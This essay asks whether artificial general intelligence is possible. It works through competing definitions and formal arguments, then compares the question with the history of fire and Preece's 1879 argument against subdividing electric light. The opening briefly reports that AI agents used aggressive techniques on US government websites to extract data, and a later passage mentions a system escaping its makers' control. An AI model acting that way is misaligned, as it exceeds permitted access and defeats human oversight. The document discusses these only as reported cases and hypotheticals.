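# Whether artificial general intelligence is possible, and why AI safety discussions often assume it

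## What it means to ask whether AGI is possible

One common definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that performs at least as well as humans on nearly all the cognitive tasks they can do. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, notes in a short history of the term that several AI companies say they intend to build AGI.

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. One large branch of it is alignment, the effort to make a system act in line with human goals and values. CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know* quotes Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), calling alignment "the core problem in AI research". Some safety researchers study systems already in use. The nonprofit lab Transluce documented AI agents (programs that carry out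 multi-step tasks for a user) using aggressive techniques on US government websites to get public data. Other researchers work on a machine that nobody has built, which would equal or exceed people in every area and which its makers might not be able to control, and it is this second kind of work that sceptics object to.

### The sceptic's argument

What follows is a reconstruction, tidier than critics usually make it.

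1. AI safety work matters only if people can build AGI.
2. Nobody has shown that they can.
3. No past discovery resembles AGI, so history gives no reason to expect it.
4. Therefore AI safety researchers presuppose what they should first establish.

To presuppose a claim is to need it for an argument without defending it.

A looser version appears in the comments under *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. The post argues that nothing in principle prevents superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability), and that even a 1% chance of it within a decade would justify precautions. One commenter objected that nobody can research the safety of a technology that does not exist, and that the burden of proof lies on whoever says it is coming. Another replied that, unlike telepathy or crystal healing, AGI would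 break no known law of physics, and pointed to how far flight advanced between 1900 and 1960.

That last exchange is partly a disagreement about the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the chances of a new one. The commenter started from all the decades in which superintelligence might conceivably arrive, which leaves any single decade with a chance far below 1%. A reply proposed counting only decades that already feature surprising progress in AI and a fair number of worried experts. The commenter then pointed to the 1840s, when Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer had people excited about machines that might carry out "the conceptions of intelligence", a century before ENIAC, the first general-purpose digital computer. These comparisons are all reasonable but give very different odds, so premise 3 needs support from actual historical cases, not just an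 assertion that there are none.

Premise 1 is too broad. People can study agents misbehaving on government websites without holding any view about AGI. Aguilera Briones (2026) concedes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a paper about the problems with the term "AGI", that alignment research on how systems behave and the risks they carry goes ahead without the term.

If the sceptic narrows the premise to work on AGI itself, it becomes stronger, but "nobody has shown that this can happen" still does not imply "this will not happen". Dam builders plan for floods that nobody has shown will come. Even if premise 2 is true, the work could still be worth doing, so long as the chance of AGI is not negligible and there is something useful to do now (the commenter denied both). A successful argument that AGI is impossible would defeat this case for the work, because it would give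 a good reason to put the chance at zero.

### Four questions that sound like one

"Can people build AGI?" can mean at least four things, and people deny each of them.

1. Is AGI possible in principle, meaning that logic, mathematics and the laws of physics do not rule it out? Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith say no, on mathematical grounds, in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*.
2. Is it achievable in practice, with methods, data, time and resources that people could actually have? The AI researcher Tim Dettmers, in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, says no, arguing from the physical reality of computation.
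3. Can present methods reach it, above all the large language models behind today's chatbots? The forum commenter says no: "something else entirely is required".
4. Will it come soon? The same commenter sees little or no evidence that it will.

A "no" to the first question settles the rest, but a "no" to a later question does not settle the earlier ones. The commenter who rejects present methods and near dates also writes that the number of steps to superintelligence is probably not infinite, which leaves the first two questions open. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, predicted in December 2025 that AGI would take five to ten years and now expects it in 2028 or 2029. Yet in April 2026 he was still listing problems researchers had to solve first: learning continuously from experience, memory over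 long tasks, and reasoning without basic mistakes. Someone can accept that all of these are real obstacles and still think AGI is possible, or even close.

So the sceptic's argument can shift between senses unnoticed. Premise 2 is easiest to believe when it means that nobody has laid out a working method. But safety work is pointless only if the answer to question 1 or 2 is a firm "no", and the lack of a working method does not establish that.

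AGI on a computer would be impossible in principle if human thinking involved something that no computer could carry out or imitate. A problem is computable if a computer could solve it by following a step-by-step procedure, and some problems are not computable. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. No program can do this correctly in every case.

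A problem is intractable if a computer could solve it in principle but the computation required grows too fast with the size of the problem to be practical. For example, a program could find the shortest route through a set of stops by checking every possible order. With 10 stops there are about 3.6 million orders. A computer that checked a billion orders a second would need about 77 years for 20 stops and roughly 490 million years for 25. If building AGI were intractable in this way, the answer to question 1 could be "yes" and the answer to question 2 still "no".

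### The answer changes with the definition

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) argues that much of the confusion over whether AGI is here, near or possible comes from people using different definitions without saying so. Four definitions show how much AGI's feasibility depends on what the term means.

Definitions of AGI usually start with breadth of thinking. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) counts an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores these abilities in ten areas, each worth 10%, which borrow from a long-established psychological theory of human abilities. This definition initially favors those who think AGI is possible, because people already have abilities in all ten areas. They are an existence proof, an actual instance showing that something is possible. But they don't prove that a computer can do the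 same, so someone who denies the possibility in principle has to find something that brains can do and computers cannot.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The existence proof does not fully cover this definition, because people show only that human-level work is possible and the charter requires better. (A machine that merely matched human thinking but ran faster or cheaper might still qualify.) Cost also matters under this definition. Aguilera Briones points out that a system can displace workers because of price and scale, whether or not it matches human cognition, and that it can match human cognition in areas with no labour market. So AGI in the charter's sense could arrive without AGI in the breadth sense, or the reverse. OpenAI has not kept to one definition. *Our vision for the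 future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work.

Some definitions of AGI include physical abilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists "high-level machine intelligence", a term common in expert surveys, for systems that can do the work of most professions at least as well as a typical person. Since professions include nursing, roofing and electrical work, a literal reading makes AGI partly a robotics problem, and a system that reasoned flawlessly but had no hands could fail to qualify. Humans still show that this combination of mental and physical abilities is possible, but achieving it in machines is harder in practice because someone must also build and power the hardware. Forecasts also differ greatly between milestones that sound nearly alike. In survey results that Aguilera Briones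 cites, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers is 2047, while full automation of labour does not reach even odds until 2116.

The last kind of definition requires an inner life. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* includes "Strong AI: Systems possessing consciousness" in a list of approaches that Google DeepMind surveyed in 2023. Some people similarly require "understanding", by which they mean more than giving the right answers. Humans are again an existence proof, but no test of performance can settle whether a machine meets this kind of definition, because the dispute is over what, if anything, the machine experiences or understands. Even if sceptics are right that no computer will ever be conscious, that would not make safety research pointless, because a system that plans well enough to escape its makers' control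 is a problem whether or not it feels anything.

The meaning of "AGI" has also changed over time. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 *Scientific American* article by George Musser, describes the researchers who rallied around the term when ambitious AI was out of fashion. Ben Goertzel, one of them, recalls that anyone who talked of building thinking machines seemed "a nutcase". The researchers expected machines to eventually pass the human level, which Goertzel calls arbitrary, and used a separate term, artificial superintelligence, for what came after. Musser reports that people now conflate generality with superhuman ability. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google complains that people who say "AGI" often mean superintelligence, or are asking "does it have a soul or is it conscious?"

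Musser proposes treating generality and level of intelligence as two separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things they hadn't been directly trained to do. Agüera y Arcas concludes that AGI arrived with those models, which would settle the question of whether it is possible. Joscha Bach, another pioneer of the field, disagrees. He thinks a truly intelligent system should read far less than a human does and learn far better, rather than train on the whole internet. Their dispute is largely about what "general" and "intelligence" should mean, so another benchmark score might not resolve it.

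Aguilera Briones ran a more formal version of the same comparison. He took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five families of definition. The claim met a definition based on task performance. It did not meet Google DeepMind's graded levels, the ten-area psychological profile, or a definition based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. He could not judge it against the economic definitions without evidence that machines were replacing workers. The exercise is limited because one person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and the evidence stops in 2025. The split between definitions still matters when reading recent announcements that AGI has arrived. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), two of the best-known announcements were made without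 any particular definition or test.

### "The Relativity of AGI"

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, formalizes the point about definitions mathematically. He argues that "this system is AGI" is an incomplete sentence, a bit like "this town is to the north", which doesn't specify what the town is north of.

To complete it, one has to name four things besides the system: a family of tasks, a distribution over them (how often each task comes up), a way of scoring performance, and a budget of resources such as computing time and memory. Majumdar then lists nine conditions a system must meet, given those choices. The simplest, breadth, requires the system to have a probability of at least 1 − δ of reaching a set score on a task drawn at random from the distribution, where δ is the failure rate one will tolerate. Other conditions cover adapting to a new task, transferring skill between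 tasks, combining skills, using tools, and keeping within constraints.

His first theorem is that the same system can pass under one distribution of tasks and fail under another. To prove it, he takes a task the system does well and a task it does badly, and puts all the weight on the first, then all of it on the second. This is valid, but no one would test generality with a single task. The proof does not show that the verdict would change between two sensible, broad selections of the things people do.

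Majumdar's second theorem concerns fragility, and his summary of it goes further than his proof. He writes that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can make a system fail, but the proof works by mixing in a task the system cannot do, with a weight greater than δ. Suppose δ is 5% and the system has no failures under the original distribution. Mixing in an impossible task at 6% makes the system fail the breadth condition, but at 4% it still passes.

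These results rule out one version of AGI. If "general" means able to solve any problem whatever, no machine qualifies, because no machine can solve the halting problem. Nor can any method be best at learning everything, because all learning methods do equally well when averaged evenly over every possible pattern in the data. No human could meet these standards either, and *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) concludes that a definition modelled on humans is not truly general. That follows if "general" is meant this strictly, but most people who hope for or fear AGI have in mind a machine that can do what people do.

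Majumdar's most dramatic theorem is that no computable procedure can examine any system whatever and always say correctly whether it is AGI. He gets this from Rice's theorem, a classic result that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. To use it, he has to assume that at least one system within the resource limits does meet his conditions for AGI. A theorem that starts from that assumption cannot show that AGI is impossible. At most it shows that nobody could have a perfect, all-purpose AGI detector. (Even this is open to question. Rice's theorem is about programs that may run for ever, while Majumdar's systems have fixed budgets, and with a finite set of tasks one could in principle run each system to the end and look.)

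Both sides still need to be precise. Majumdar calls predictions of AGI's arrival date category errors when they name no tasks and no way of judging them. By the same reasoning, "AGI will never happen" is just as incomplete. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) similarly observes that flat denials already assume some specific definition is available.

The missing details are not especially hard to supply. *Clarifying and Predicting AGI*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, defines a "t-AGI" as a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts are given time t for each task. A one-second AGI has to recognise objects and answer trivia; a one-hour AGI has to sit exams, write short articles and do most white-collar tasks. Someone still has to list the tasks, but after that, "no one will ever build a one-hour AGI" is a definite claim that evidence can count for or against.

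## Fire: control of something found in nature

Fire is the oldest candidate for testing the sceptic's claim that no past discovery resembles AGI. People controlled it long before anyone could explain it. Until Antoine Lavoisier worked out in the late eighteenth century that burning is a rapid combination with oxygen, the leading theory held that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, which doesn't exist. People cooked with fire despite this mistake, and by Lavoisier's time they had been smelting metal for roughly 5,000 years and firing pottery for much longer.

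Gowlett (2016), in *The discovery of fire by humans*, argues that the discovery was a set of processes spread over a very long time. Using natural fires, keeping a fire alive, and making one at will are separate abilities, and each leaves different traces in the ground. A group could have used natural fires without being able to keep one alive, or done both without being able to make one.

### Using natural fire

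Lightning starts fires wherever there is enough dry vegetation, so hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) would have seen many fires once they moved into open country more than 2 million years ago. Gowlett thinks they first approached these fires to look for food. Many bird species follow fires to catch fleeing animals. A hominin could have picked up eggs, lizards and rodents, some of them cooked by accident.

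This "fire foraging" requires no control over fire, which makes it a plausible starting point. It also leaves no archaeological traces that could be distinguished from those of an ordinary wildfire. The evidence for it comes mostly from the behavior of living animals, including savanna chimpanzees, which stay calm and act sensibly around fire.

The physical evidence is better where the burning is in a place wildfires don't reach. Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa is the best example. Researchers had already found wood ash, burnt bone and heat-damaged stone tools there in a layer about a million years old. In *New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave*, Marin-Monfort, Shaw and colleagues (2026) tested small animal bones from that layer and from a deeper one dated to between 1.79 and 1.07 million years ago. The spot was about 30 metres inside the cave at the time.

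Colour alone is a poor guide to burning, because manganese can stain a bone black and fluoride can whiten it. The team therefore used two tests. One used infrared spectroscopy to detect a change in bone mineral that happens above about 537°C. The other used blue light, under which burnt bone glows when viewed through a red filter. All 32 of the white and grey bones from the deeper layer showed signs of burning in both tests, as did 21 of 39 from the upper layer.

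Most of these bones came from owl pellets that carpeted the cave floor, so they aren't evidence of cooking, but they do show that the floor caught fire. Marin-Monfort and colleagues think hominins were responsible, probably *Homo erectus* carrying fire in from outside and keeping it going until it burnt out. Because the pellets were flammable, a small fire could have spread, so we can't tell from the extent of the burning how big a fire anyone was tending.

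Open-air sites are harder to interpret. Koobi Fora and Chesowanja, both in Kenya and both about 1.5 million years old, have heated sediment or baked clay near stone tools. Gowlett finds it hard to rule out that the clay at Chesowanja came from a natural fire nearby. *Organic geochemical evidence of human-controlled fires at Acheulean site of Valdocarros II* reports that researchers widely doubt that anyone controlled fire at either site.

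It is also hard to say how common fire was. Of the hundreds of known sites between 2 and 1 million years old, Gowlett counts at most five with evidence of burning. But ash can blow away from a site where stone tools remain, and some of the evidence may be invisible to the eye. *Hidden signatures of early fire at Evron Quarry (1.0 to 0.8 Mya)* (Stepka, Azuri and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of fire at a site in Israel that had no visible signs of it.

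### Keeping a fire alive

Keeping a fire going takes much more work than visiting a natural one, because somebody has to gather fuel and stand guard while the others find food. In the north, natural fire is seasonal. Gowlett uses Alaska, where fires burn mostly from June to September, as a stand-in for parts of ice age Europe. Anyone there who wanted warmth in January would have had to keep a fire burning since the summer.

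The main sign of a tended fire is burning that stays in one spot or returns to it. Gesher Benot Ya'aqov, a lakeside site in Israel nearly 800,000 years old, has no obvious hearth, but archaeologists inferred one from tiny flint chips. In one level they recovered more than 73,000 chips, of which 563 were burnt. Nearly 60% of the burnt chips lay within 3.25 of the 25.6 square metres excavated. A wildfire should have scorched flint over a much wider area.

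Alperson-Afil, Richter and Goren-Inbar (2017), in *Evaluating the intensity of fire*, then checked whether the heat faded with distance, as it should around a hearth. They used thermoluminescence. Flint slowly stores energy from natural radiation and releases it as light when heated, so a chip that has been in a fire gives a different signal from one that hasn't. They took samples along a line of about 4 metres from the middle of the cluster. Closest to the middle, four of the five visibly burnt chips had been strongly heated. At the far end, none of the three had. They tested only 28 chips in all, which is a small sample, but the heating did fade with distance as expected.

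Beeches Pit, a site in eastern England about 400,000 years old, has clearer signs of a controlled fire. Archaeologists fitted back together 27 flakes that someone had struck off while shaping a handaxe. Only two had reddened from heat, which fits a couple of flakes falling into a campfire but would be hard to explain if the whole area had burned.

Traces of fire become much more common from about this time. *The use of ash at Late Lower Paleolithic Qesem Cave, Israel* describes a fireplace about 300,000 years old, with many layers of ash covering about 4 square metres. Fire use wasn't universal, though. Gowlett points to the Caune d'Arago, a cave in southern France with more than half a million flints and bones, none of them burnt before 400,000 years ago.

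### Making fire at will

A fire burns the same way whether people lit it or kept an existing one going, so archaeologists can't tell which happened from the ashes and have to find the tools used to light it. Wooden fire drills rot, and Gowlett's example of an unmistakable one, from a cave in Peru, is only about 2,000 years old. The other traditional tools are a piece of flint and a lump of pyrite, an iron mineral that throws sparks when struck. Until recently, the oldest direct evidence of fire-making was a few dozen handaxes from Neanderthal sites in France, about 50,000 years old. Their wear matches that on modern test pieces struck with pyrite.

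Davis, Hatch and colleagues (2025), in *Earliest evidence of making fire*, report a much older case from Barnham in Suffolk, at more than 400,000 years. They found a patch of reddened sediment about 55 by 30 centimetres, with four heat-shattered handaxes close by, and ran four tests to see whether it was a hearth:

- Under the microscope, the red colour came from haematite, which forms when iron-rich sediment is heated. Sediment from just beside the patch showed no heating.
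- The team heated unburnt sediment from the site in a laboratory and compared its magnetic properties with the patch. The closest match came after twelve or more heatings of four hours each, where a passing wildfire would be expected to heat the ground once.
- Burning wood produces a family of compounds called polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons. Natural fires give mostly the lighter ones, which can travel far, while hot campfires leave more of the heavier ones nearby. Only the patch had more heavy than light.
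- Infrared spectroscopy showed that some of the sediment had passed 750°C.

The second test deserves some caution. The patch was much less magnetic than the laboratory samples, perhaps because unheated clay had since mixed into it, and Davis and colleagues say only that there were several short burns. Still, the four results together are good evidence of a hearth that people returned to.

None of this shows that they lit the fire. The argument that they did depends on two small fragments of pyrite, neither of which came from the hearth. One lay about 45 metres to the east, among heated flints. The other lay on the surface of the ancient soil in a different trench, and may have moved. Pyrite is rare in the area. Surveys of more than 121,000 stones from 26 sites in the region, over 33,000 of them from around Barnham, found none, so somebody probably carried the fragments in. They could have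 picked up an unusual stone for another reason, but since there were repeated fires at the site, the most likely reason is that they used it to light them.

Even people who accept the find disagree about what it shows. Dennis Sandgathe, an archaeologist at Simon Fraser University, told Scientific American that he is convinced by Barnham but thinks hominins discovered and forgot fire-making many times. He says archaeologists have dug dozens of sites from this part of the Stone Age, and none of the others has produced pyrite. That argument is weaker than it sounds. *Neandertal fire-making technology inferred from microwear analysis* (Sorensen, Claude and Soressi, 2018) explains that pyrite breaks down in humid air, so most discarded pieces have probably crumbled away. The Barnham fragments had turned entirely into other iron minerals.

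In *Sparking ancient fires*, the palaeoanthropologist John Hawks rejects the headlines about Barnham "pushing back" fire-making, and points to extensive evidence that hominins were managing fire at many earlier sites. The oldest surviving fire-making kit is unlikely to be the first one used. Gowlett suspects that lighting a fire mattered less than people assume. Rubbing a stick in a wooden groove takes strength and only basic skill, and a group that looked after its fire and had friendly neighbours might rarely have needed to light a new one.

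### Losing the skill

Sandgathe's view that fire-making came and went has some support from recent peoples. *Use it or lose it* (Arinyo i Prats, Sandgathe and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 93 hunter-gatherer groups that found five unable to make fire when ethnographers recorded their customs. The Sirionó of Bolivia said they used to know how. If all their fires went out, they raided a nearby settlement for another.

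Some Neanderthals may also have used fire without being able to make it. At seven European sites, archaeologists found more burnt stone in layers from warm periods than in layers from cold ones. We would expect the opposite if Neanderthals could light fires at will. Sandgathe suggests that they depended on wildfires, which lightning starts less often in a cold, dry climate. Critics reply that wildfires never stopped altogether, so Neanderthals would not have forgotten how to use them.

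Arinyo i Prats and colleagues built a mathematical model to test that reply. It starts with N people who know how to turn a wildfire into a campfire, which takes skills such as choosing an ember, carrying it home alight and drying kindling. Each time a wildfire comes along, they practise and the number of experts returns to N. Between wildfires, the number decays exponentially, reaching N × e^(−t/τ) after t years, where a larger τ means the group forgets more slowly. If the number falls below one, the group loses the skill permanently.

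The longest gap between fires that the group can go through without losing the skill is therefore τ × ln N. With 43 experts and τ at four years, that is 15 years. Doubling the number of experts would add less than three years, so group size matters little in the model. Irregular timing matters far more, because a single long gap in a thousand years is enough for the group to lose the skill. The group can keep the skill with one fire every 14 years if the fires are evenly spaced, but it is likely to lose it even with one every four years on average if their timing is very erratic.

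With most of the combinations of values the researchers tried, the group lost the skill within a thousand years. This doesn't show that real Neanderthals probably lost it, because the result depends on which values were chosen, and the imaginary group can never borrow an ember from anyone, as the Sirionó plainly could. The model is still a reply to the critics' narrower point, because in it people can keep seeing occasional wildfires and still forget how to use them.

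### How far the comparison with AGI holds

Fire is a counterexample to the common argument that nobody can build AGI without first understanding intelligence. People kept fires for hundreds of thousands of years, and later learned to make them, without a correct idea of what fire was. So the lack of a theory of intelligence doesn't by itself show that people can't build AGI.

However, much of this success came from fire's ability to spread to new fuel. Anyone with an ember can start more fires without knowing how fire works. Lightning was just as visible, but for nearly all of history nobody could use it, because a bolt ends before anyone can carry it away or feed it.

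Human intelligence can also be observed in nature, and it lasts longer than lightning, but it doesn't spread the way a flame does. Raising a child is the closest equivalent to feeding an ember, and it produces another human. No amount of tending a mind will copy it into a machine. Stored text doesn't keep thinking going the way an ember keeps a fire going, so training large language models on human writing isn't a close parallel either, though some might argue that it is. Whether a machine can learn to think from text is an open question that the comparison with fire doesn't help answer.

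Striking a spark is a better parallel for building AGI, because it produces fire from materials that aren't already burning. Here too, the fire-makers had advantages. They knew what they were trying to make, each attempt took few resources, and they could see within moments whether it had worked. Toolmakers had also been handling stone and probably wood for a very long time, so they would have known that rubbing things together makes them hot. AI researchers can run experiments too, but these can be enormously expensive, and the competing definitions of AGI show that researchers don't agree on what success would look like.

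The history of fire also gives no basis for estimating how long AGI might take. Some 600,000 years separate the million-year-old ashes at Wonderwerk, which are evidence of fire use, from the pyrite at Barnham, which is evidence of fire-making. The true gap could be much shorter, since earlier fire-making tools may have decayed. Whatever its length, the people of that period lived in small, scattered groups without writing, and a group could lose a skill when the last person who knew it died.

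## Electric light: a known effect and a mistaken impossibility argument

Electric light is a closer analogy to AGI than fire is, because people had to make it, while fire already existed in nature. Experts also argued mathematically that the inventors' goal was impossible. William Preece, a senior engineer in the British Post Office's telegraph service, published the best-known version of this argument in 1879, the year of Thomas Edison's successful lamp.

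The basic effect was old by then. An electric current heats whatever it flows through, and a thin or poorly conducting piece can get hot enough to glow, an effect called incandescence. Schroeder (1923), in *History of Electric Light*, dates the first demonstration to about 1802, when the English chemist Humphry Davy passed current through strips of metal and found that platinum would glow for some time without oxidising. About 1809 Davy produced a second kind of light by touching together two sticks of charcoal wired to a battery of 2,000 cells, then drawing them about three inches apart. The current crossed the gap in a brilliant flame, which he called an arc after its shape. By one estimate, running the battery for this demonstration cost six dollars a minute.

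### Seventy years of failed lamps

The glowing wire seemed the better basis for a small lamp, and inventors kept trying to make one. In 1840 William Grove lit the auditorium of the Royal Institution in London with coils of platinum under upturned glass tumblers. But platinum gives little light unless it is close to melting, and Grove's batteries were very expensive. In 1841 Frederick De Moleyns patented a lamp that used powdered charcoal in a globe with most of the air pumped out, but the charcoal evaporated and soon blackened the glass.

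The American J. W. Starr came close to the design that eventually worked. His 1845 lamp had a carbon rod in the vacuum above a column of mercury. It blackened too, and Starr died at 25 on the voyage home from promoting it in England. In 1872 the Russian inventor Lodyguine lit a St Petersburg dockyard with about 200 nitrogen-filled graphite lamps. The Russian Academy of Sciences gave him 50,000 roubles, but the lamps lasted only about twelve hours and the business failed.

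Anyone looking at this record in 1879 could reasonably have given up on the idea, as did Mattieu Williams, a journalist who had helped promote Starr's lamp. The Engineer's *This week in 1882* quotes him writing in February 1879 that electric light was a splendid scientific achievement but, wherever cost mattered, "a complete and hopeless failure".

However, the lamps had failed for particular reasons, some of which were disappearing. Michael Faraday had found in 1831 that moving a magnet near a wire generates current. By the early 1870s manufacturers were selling dynamos, machines that use this principle to turn motion into electricity, so a lamp no longer needed a costly battery. New mercury pumps could also remove far more air from a bulb. A carbon lamp needed this better vacuum to last, because hot carbon burns away if even a little oxygen is left.

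Critics complained that electric light had been around for more than 30 years without general adoption. Paget Higgs, an engineer who surveyed the field in 1879, replied in *The Electric Light in Its Practical Application* that laboratories had known how to make gas for much longer than that before anyone used it for lighting.

Arc lamps were already in use. One went into the Dungeness lighthouse in England in 1862, and by the end of the 1870s others lit boulevards in Paris. They were far too bright for a living room, and Louis Schwendler, who studied electric lighting for Indian railway stations, found their hissing "simply unbearable" in a quiet room.

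Even outdoors, one very bright lamp wastes much of its light on the area closest to it. George Deacon, Liverpool's engineer, imagined a 6,000-candle arc lamp in the middle of a circular space 500 feet across. He calculated that about 125 ordinary gas lamps, giving only 2,000 candles between them, would light the space better. Electric lighting needed to supply many small lamps from one source, as gas did. People called this the problem of "subdividing" the electric light.

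### Preece's argument

Preece set out his argument in the *Philosophical Magazine*, and Higgs retells it with the algebra. The argument starts from the law that the heat in any part of a circuit is proportional to the square of the current multiplied by that part's resistance. A battery or dynamo also has resistance, so it heats up along with the lamps.

Suppose someone connects n identical lamps in parallel, so that the current has a separate path through each one. The extra paths lower the lamps' combined resistance to 1/n of the resistance of one lamp. With enough lamps, this is tiny compared with the resistance of the source, so Preece drops it from the denominator of his formula. The total heat in the lamps then falls in proportion to 1/n. Since n lamps share that heat, the heat in each falls in proportion to 1/n². With ten times as many lamps, each would get a hundredth of the heat.

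Connecting the lamps end to end, in series, gives the same 1/n² for a different reason. Each added lamp raises the total resistance, which reduces the current.

Light should decrease even more than heat, because a wire below a certain temperature doesn't glow at all, and two wires have twice as much material to heat as one. Preece also concluded that if a steam engine doing a fixed amount of work drove a dynamo with n lamps, the light from each lamp would fall as 1/n² in series and 1/n³ in parallel. These laws applied only "beyond certain limits", but he thought existing machines reached the limit at five or six lamps. According to Higgs, this demonstration showed that extensive subdivision was "hopeless".

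Preece is more famously quoted as calling subdivision "an absolute ignis fatuus", a will-o'-the-wisp. Frank Dyer and Thomas Martin's 1910 biography of Edison quotes this from an address, not from this paper. The quotation matches the paper's conclusion but omits its reasoning.

Others shared Preece's doubts. Schwendler estimated that electric light was about 50 times cheaper than light from burning fuel if it all came from a single arc, but he wrote that dividing it "must result in an engineering failure". Deacon reported that the eminent men who had studied electricity mathematically generally didn't think economical subdivision was a promising subject for experiments. Experts weren't unanimous, though. Higgs printed Preece's proof but still predicted in his preface that electric light would eventually come into general use.

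The British parliamentary inquiry of 1879 is sometimes unfairly grouped with these pessimists. UK Parliament's *Lighting by Electricity* records that the committee had to consider regulatory questions: whether local authorities should be allowed to adopt electric lighting, and on what terms gas and other companies could supply it. The committee, chaired by the scientist and politician Lyon Playfair, reported in June. History Today's *The Rise of the Electricity Supply Industry* quotes its view that electric lighting was "developing with remarkable rapidity" and that it would be "lamentable" for legislation to get in the way.

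Playfair stayed interested in Edison's light. According to the Edison archive's summary of a *Letter from Lyon Playfair to Thomas Alva Edison, October 27th, 1879*, he asked to visit Edison's laboratory before sailing for England and asked whether the light was ready to show.

### Working through the circuit

The following illustration uses round numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A source with voltage E (its electrical pressure) and internal resistance r feeds n parallel lamps, each with resistance R. The lamps' combined resistance is R/n, so the total current is E/(r + R/n). The voltage across the lamps is therefore ER/(nr + R). Squaring that and dividing by R gives the power each lamp receives:

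E²R/(nr + R)²

Two example circuits each have an E of 100 volts. In the first, the lamps and the source each have a resistance of 1 ohm. In the second, each lamp has a resistance of 100 ohms and the source has a resistance of 0.1 ohm.

| Number of lamps | Power per lamp, R = 1 and r = 1 | Power per lamp, R = 100 and r = 0.1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2,500 W | 99.8 W |
| 10 | 83 W | 98 W |
| 100 | 1 W | 83 W |
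| 1,000 | 0.01 W | 25 W |

The first circuit behaves as Preece feared. With ten lamps, about 91% of the energy heats the source. In the second circuit, also with ten lamps, the source wastes only about 1% of the energy, and each lamp is almost as bright as it would be alone.

Preece's algebra is correct for both circuits. Even in the second, adding lamps eventually makes the power per lamp fall roughly as 1/n². This starts to matter when n gets close to R/r, which is 1 in the first circuit and 1,000 in the second. Preece's conclusion that extensive subdivision was hopeless required this ratio to be small. The laws of physics don't require that, and he was relying on the lamps and machines people had in 1879.

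Even the word "subdivision" was misleading, because it suggests a fixed amount of electricity to share out. Ten lamps in the second circuit draw nearly ten times as much power as one, and the steam engine burns more coal to supply it. In his calculation for the dynamo, Preece assumed that the engine's work was constant. He acknowledged that this was true only once the machine had reached its limit, but a bigger machine or an additional one can supply more power.

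In arguing that there would be more material to heat, he also assumed that each new wire would be as thick as the old one. A much finer filament has less material to heat and less surface to lose heat from, so it can glow on much less power.

### Edison's lamp and the system around it

Edison began work on the problem in 1878 at his laboratory in Menlo Park, New Jersey. According to Schroeder, his first lamps used platinum and were meant to run in series, the standard arrangement for arc lamps. He then decided that this arrangement was unsuitable for houses, because switching off one lamp would switch off the rest. He wanted electricity to work like gas, with a constant pressure in the mains and each customer free to turn a lamp on or off.

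The dynamo needed a very low internal resistance to keep the voltage steady as people switched on lamps. Edison's critics told him this was the wrong way to design one. Scientists had shown that a battery delivers the most power when the resistance outside it equals the resistance inside. Its efficiency is then 50%, and they took this to be the highest efficiency possible.

Following that rule does get the most power out of a given battery, but it doesn't minimize waste. A single lamp in the first circuit above meets the rule exactly, so 2,500 watts go to the lamp and another 2,500 heat the source. A lamp in the second circuit gets far less power, but that is nearly all the power the source produces. Edison built a dynamo that Schroeder describes as 90% efficient.

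The lamps had to have a high resistance so that each would draw only a small current, which also saved copper. Ten 1-ohm lamps, each at 100 volts, would draw 1,000 amperes in total and need very thick wires, while ten 100-ohm lamps would draw 10 amperes.

Edison first tried to get the resistance from a long, fine platinum wire wound on a spool of pipe clay. He coated the wire with zirconium oxide to protect it from the air, but he didn't know that the oxide conducts electricity when hot, and it short-circuited the lamp. He had also noticed that heating platinum several times made it harder, which he attributed to gas escaping from the metal. He therefore tried platinum in a vacuum, where more gas might escape. These lamps were expensive, but the improved vacuum gave him a reason to return to carbon.

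Edison's lamp of 21 October 1879 had a filament of carbonised sewing thread inside an all-glass bulb. While pumping air out of the bulb, he passed a gentle current through the filament to drive out trapped gas, then kept pumping for another eight hours until no more came out. The lamp burned for 45 hours. Filaments of carbonised paper soon lasted several hundred hours, and by the end of the year he was showing the system to crowds at Menlo Park.

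Figures from Schroeder allow a rough comparison with the illustration. By late 1881, Edison's standard lamps ran on 110 volts and one horsepower could power ten of them, so each had a resistance of about 160 ohms. His 1879 dynamo could supply about 60 amperes at 100 volts. If it was 90% efficient, its internal resistance was at most about 0.2 ohms. The ratio R/r was therefore in the high hundreds, much closer to that of the second circuit than to that of the first.

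Joseph Swan, an English inventor, had publicly shown a carbon lamp in Newcastle in December 1878. A magazine annoyed him by claiming that Edison was the first to use carbon in such a high vacuum. In an 1880 talk printed in *Chemical News and Journal of Physical Science*, Swan reminded his audience that he had shown them a lamp of glass, platinum and carbon two years earlier. The two men's British companies merged in 1883. Edison therefore can't take sole credit for a lasting filament. His clearer answer to Preece was a high-resistance lamp matched to a low-resistance source.

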